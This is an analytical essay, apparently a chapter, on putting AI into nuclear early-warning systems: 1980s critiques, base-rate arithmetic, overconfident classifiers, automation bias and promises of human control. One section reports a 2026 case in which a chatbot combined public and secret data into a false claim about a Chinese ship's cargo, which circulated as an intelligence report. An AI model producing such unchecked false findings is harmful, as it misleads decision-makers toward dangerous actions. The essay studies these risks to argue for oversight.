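In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for much of the Pentagon's long-range research, proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million program. It was supposed to produce a robot vehicle that could scout and attack on its own, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system. The last of these would monitor incoming information, suggest courses of action, send orders, and compare events with what planners had expected.

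Three members of CPSR, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, assessed the program in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. DARPA wanted AI partly because battles were becoming too fast and unpredictable for commanders to manage. The three argued that a computer is most likely to act inappropriately in unpredictable situations, because nobody has prepared it for them. They therefore opposed using AI for decisions in which an error could be devastating.

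DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied in the magazine the following month. He had more faith in the technology than the critics he was answering. At a Senate hearing on missile defense in April 1984, he had suggested that it might keep a president from making a mistake.

Borning sided with CPSR. He expected a battle management system to respond usefully only in situations that its experts had anticipated and written rules for. He also worried about automated data fusion, in which a computer combines reports from many sensors into a single picture, because a machine does not detect when a situation is beyond its competence, while a human analyst can report that the data are unfamiliar.

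Parnas devoted one of his resignation essays to AI, and first distinguished two meanings of the term. Some people used it for any program that solved a problem only human intelligence could solve before. Others used it for the method of asking experts for their rules of thumb and writing those rules into a program. He admired some programs of the first kind, but thought each succeeded through careful study of its particular problem and offered no general technique for missile defense.

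Parnas called the rule-based method dangerous. Experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers added a new rule whenever they found a case that the old ones did not cover. As a result, nobody could predict the program's behavior well. The method's standard success story was a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, and Parnas had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. Missile defense also had no experts to copy, and he doubted that anyone could watch objects in ballistic flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

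Most AI now learns from examples instead of rules. Engineers give a program many radar tracks, each with a label such as "missile" or "satellite", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can pick up differences that no expert could put into words, so the lack of experts is no longer a decisive objection. But somebody still has to know the right labels. American engineers know them for their own test flights, but not for decoys that an enemy has never flown where American sensors could see them.

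### What AI would do in a warning system

American warning systems already use some automation to detect and track possible missiles, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes two projects that would automate more of this work. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that learns to use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project shows that a machine-learning program already judges live warnings of nuclear attack. Russia and China publish even less about their systems.

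Supporters expect three benefits. AI could better distinguish real launches from false ones, for instance by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could detect unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. It could also process the data faster, leaving people more time to decide.

The old false alerts are a fair test of the first two benefits because their causes are reasonably well known. No one has measured what such software could have done, so the middle column below is a judgment.

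| False alert | What AI might have added | What simpler measures could do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | A warning that the display matched no sensor | Keep tests on a separate computer |
| Mount Hebo radar, October 1979 | A better guess that the object was space debris | Wait for a second radar |
| Failed chip, June 1980 | Little, since the sensors were working | Add error-detecting codes |
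| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | Recognition of the glare, but only after earlier examples | Watch from a second angle |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Little, since nothing that large had flown from there before | Deliver the launch notice |

The supporters' case is strongest when a sensor detects a real object and someone has to identify it. NORAD held dozens of conferences a year on such detections, and a program trained on decades of them could probably identify many of the objects faster than people can. The computer faults that started the debate needed only ordinary engineering to fix.

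About eight minutes remain after radar confirms an attack by land-based missiles. If AI software cut the assessment made in that time from three minutes to half a minute, the president would have two and a half more minutes, though radar would not detect the attack any sooner. The president would keep the extra time only if planners did not use it to justify a plan that depends on a quick launch.

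Claims that AI will find connections analysts miss also call for some caution. One night during the Suez crisis in 1956, American officers received four alarming reports from the Middle East. The reports fitted together well but were unrelated, and software that searches for connections would very likely have linked them.

### Promises about human control

Governments have mostly answered fears about AI by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision.

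On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control, though most nuclear-armed states did not support it.

These commitments differ in force. A new administration can replace a posture review. The statement by Biden and Xi gave neither country a way to verify the other's compliance, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The act of Congress is law, but it sets out a policy without specifying a test that a system must pass.

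They also differ in scope. The posture review covered "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out, while the statement by Biden and Xi covered only the decision. A country could keep the narrower promise and still give its president a machine-produced assessment that nobody had checked. Johnson's lawsuit had a similar weakness, since the government could always answer that a person would decide. It is harder to say how much a person's decision is worth when all the information behind it comes from one program. An incident in 2026, which did not involve nuclear warning, shows how that can happen.

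### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the error for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

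The error began with an analyst at Special Operations Command who was studying intelligence about the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst put questions to a chatbot. Chatbots are built on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible new text. This one combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

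Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes an extract from a CNN report that relied on four unnamed people who knew about the episode. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. CNN did not name these officials or say what had made them look.

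The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The public account therefore relies on anonymous sources, and officials have neither confirmed nor denied it.

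CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Without the chatbot's answers, outsiders cannot tell whether it invented a fact, misread a real document or gave a guess that the analyst treated as a finding.

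It is also debatable how dangerous the incident was. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that it could have led to human extinction, which is a long way from what CNN reported. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been a serious provocation, but it could have led to extinction only if China had responded with force and both governments had let the fighting grow. Hart and Goldwater made the same kind of argument about the bomber crews who started their engines in 1980. The argument is a little weaker here, because crews can shut down their engines but nobody can undo an armed boarding, especially if someone gets shot.

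Biddle's stronger point is that the error happened under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, a person sent out the report, and other people planned the operation, so a rule that humans must stay in control would not have changed any of this.

Chinese analysts drew practical lessons from the case. Shen Yi of Fudan University, quoted by Feng, wants China and the United States to set up ways to keep technical failures from growing into crises. Shen says they could do this without sharing algorithms or military data. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

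Agahi uses a different example from the same war, the American strike of 28 February on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. The strike is a less clear case of AI error. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans.

### A fluent error and an incoherent one

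The false data of June 1980 looked false because the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. The report about the ship, by contrast, was internally consistent, and Schuler notes that its familiar format apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product.

Format also helped cause the 1980 alerts. NORAD's filler messages resembled real warnings, and engineers later made them different. A similar rule for intelligence work would keep a chatbot's answer from looking like a finished report, for example by marking each statement that no person has checked against its source. But according to Schuler, military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

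The report about the ship resembles the November 1979 alert more than those of June 1980, because it looked plausible until people checked the information behind it. In 1979, officers checked the simulated attack against sensor data. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the intelligence behind the report, and they had until the operation began to do so. The officers in 1979 needed less than six minutes, but only because the sensor data were already arriving at their posts.

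Borning was right to be suspicious of data fusion. After 1980, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with data that came directly from the sensors. If software merges all the sources before anyone sees them, an officer has nothing to compare the combined picture with. Designers can avoid this by sending the raw feeds to a separate display without passing them through the software. An officer can then use the combined picture and still check it against the raw data.

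### What one alert is worth

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and a detector almost never misses an attack but gives one false alert every 10,000 days. Over a million days, it would report about one real attack and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alert is real would be about 1 percent.

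The chance that an alert is real is approximately pd/(pd + f), where p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the system detects it, and f is the chance of a false alert that day. When attacks are rare, f matters far more than d. If a false alert is 100 times as likely as an attack, raising d from 99 percent to 99.9 percent increases the chance that an alert is real only from 0.98 percent to 0.99 percent, while cutting f by a factor of ten increases it to 9 percent.

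| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| Ordinary day, better detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 days | 9% |
| Ordinary day, much better detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 days | 50% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | 91% |
| Severe crisis that also causes errors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 days | 50% |

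The real warning system of 1979 did much worse than this imaginary detector. NORAD held two threat assessment conferences that year. If the chance of an attack was one in a million a day, each conference had only about a one in 5,500 chance of being about a real attack, so officers who doubted their screens were reasoning correctly.

The same arithmetic explains why a crisis is so dangerous. When leaders think an attack is a thousand times as likely as before, they judge the same alert from the same detector to be probably true instead of almost certainly false. They are right to do so if an attack really is that much more likely. But nobody can measure the chance of an attack, and if fear has made leaders overestimate it a thousandfold, they will believe the alert is 91 percent likely to be true when it is still 99 percent likely to be false. AI that discriminates better would improve f,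 but it can do very little about p, which depends on what the other government intends.

The analyst who asked a chatbot about a ship faced a similar problem. If one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear components and the chatbot wrongly reported them on one ship in 100, about 99 percent of its reports of nuclear components would be wrong. These rates are invented, but they show why a surprising answer about a rare event needs much more checking than a routine one.

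A second detector makes alerts much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. If each detector gives one false alert in 10,000 days, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days, and a double alert on an ordinary day is then 99 percent likely to be real. If one in every hundred false alerts from the first detector also triggers one from the second, the figure drops to 50 percent, and if one in ten does, to 9 percent. Running satellite and radar data through the same machine-learning program could create this kind of shared error. Two programs trained on the same examples might also share errors, much as separate teams of programmers made some of the same mistakes.

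### Rare events and missing specifications

Borning's complaint that nobody could rehearse a nuclear crisis applies fully to AI. A program that learns needs examples, and there has never been a real attack to learn from. Engineers can use data from thousands of missile tests, but a single missile fired over a known range does not look like a mass attack. To show a program a mass attack, they need simulations, which contain the designers' assumptions about how an attack would unfold. A program trained on simulated attacks might well have classified the test data of November 1979 as an attack with high confidence, because it had been trained to detect data like these.

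Engineers can test a new AI program on old sensor recordings, if the military has kept them, an improvement that the critics of the 1980s did not foresee. By the 3/t rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector gives no more than one false alert in 10,000 days takes 30,000 days without a false alert, or about 82 years. Engineers can run a program on years of recordings in a much shorter time and learn how often it would have raised a false alarm in peacetime. This weakens Borning's objection for ordinary conditions but not for a crisis, because the recordings contain hardly any crises, and each new type of satellite or radar makes older recordings less relevant.

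Smith's argument about specifications has become stronger. Engineers can at least try to write down what an ordinary program should do in each case. For a learned program, they can state the goal, such as telling missiles from everything else, but they use learning because they can't write out exactly how to do it. They therefore have no complete specification to check the program against, as they would need for a proof like the one for seL4. They can sometimes prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes to one particular input will not change the answer.

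Parnas objected that rule-based programs grew by trial and error until nobody could predict their behavior, and the same objection applies to learned programs. When engineers retrain a program to correct a mistake, they may change its answers in cases it used to get right. They can repeat all the old tests after each change, but this catches new errors only in the cases they have thought to test.

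Whether a machine can detect its own limits is a more complicated question than it was in 1987, because many learned programs now attach a probability to each answer. A common method gives every category a score, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If a program has three categories and scores an object 7 for "missile", 0 for "aircraft" and 0 for "satellite", the probability of a missile is e⁷/(e⁷ + 2), or 99.8 percent. This number only compares the three categories with one another. If the object belongs to none of them, the program may still report 99.8 percent, just as the warning system at Thule reportedly gave a 99.9 percent certainty of attack when it detected the rising moon.

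Engineers can add a separate check for inputs unlike anything in the training examples, which might have flagged the moon. This would be a real advance on the systems Borning described. But its designers would have to decide how unusual an input must be before the check flags it, and an actual attack would also be unlike anything in the training examples. If officers are told to distrust every flagged input, they may distrust the warning of an actual attack.

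### When people trust the machine too much

In 1980, officials relied on people to catch the computers' errors, and AI could weaken that safeguard even if people stay in the loop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could lead warning center staff to believe a false alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, which could delay the response to a real attack.

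Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in an experiment they published in 2024, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know how much participants' willingness to change their answers depended on what they already knew about AI.

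People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew the most. If officers react the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at catching its errors.

This is one of the better studies of the question because of its large sample, but the participants were members of the public who faced no real danger. Trained officers might check more carefully, but they might also have less time, and they would know that rejecting a true warning could lead to millions of deaths.

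A case from combat suggests that training does not always help. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

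Automation bias could let many more false alerts through, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose three officers review each false alert, and each independently misses one in ten. Out of 1,000 false alerts, one gets past all three. If automation bias makes each officer miss half of them, 125 get through, even though the same three officers still review every alert. If the officers also see the same AI assessment, their errors are no longer independent, and the number could be higher still.

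Fewer false alerts could also make officers less able to deal with those that remain. NORAD's many routine conferences in 1980 gave its staff constant practice in comparing sensors and dismissing harmless launches. If software handled nearly all of these, officers would seldom practice, and they would see mainly the cases the software had classified as likely attacks.

Leveson would avoid the problem by keeping AI out of critical nuclear systems, but the Pentagon is moving in the other direction. According to Schuler, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the American military "AI-first", with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to what the strategy calls "kill chain execution". The Pentagon's principles still require AI systems to be reliable and traceable, and they make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgment.

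If AI enters the warning system, the design of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests a simple precaution. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Duty officers could likewise record what they think the raw sensor data show before the software displays its assessment. This would add some seconds to a process that has few to spare, but everyone on the call could then see any difference between the two assessments.
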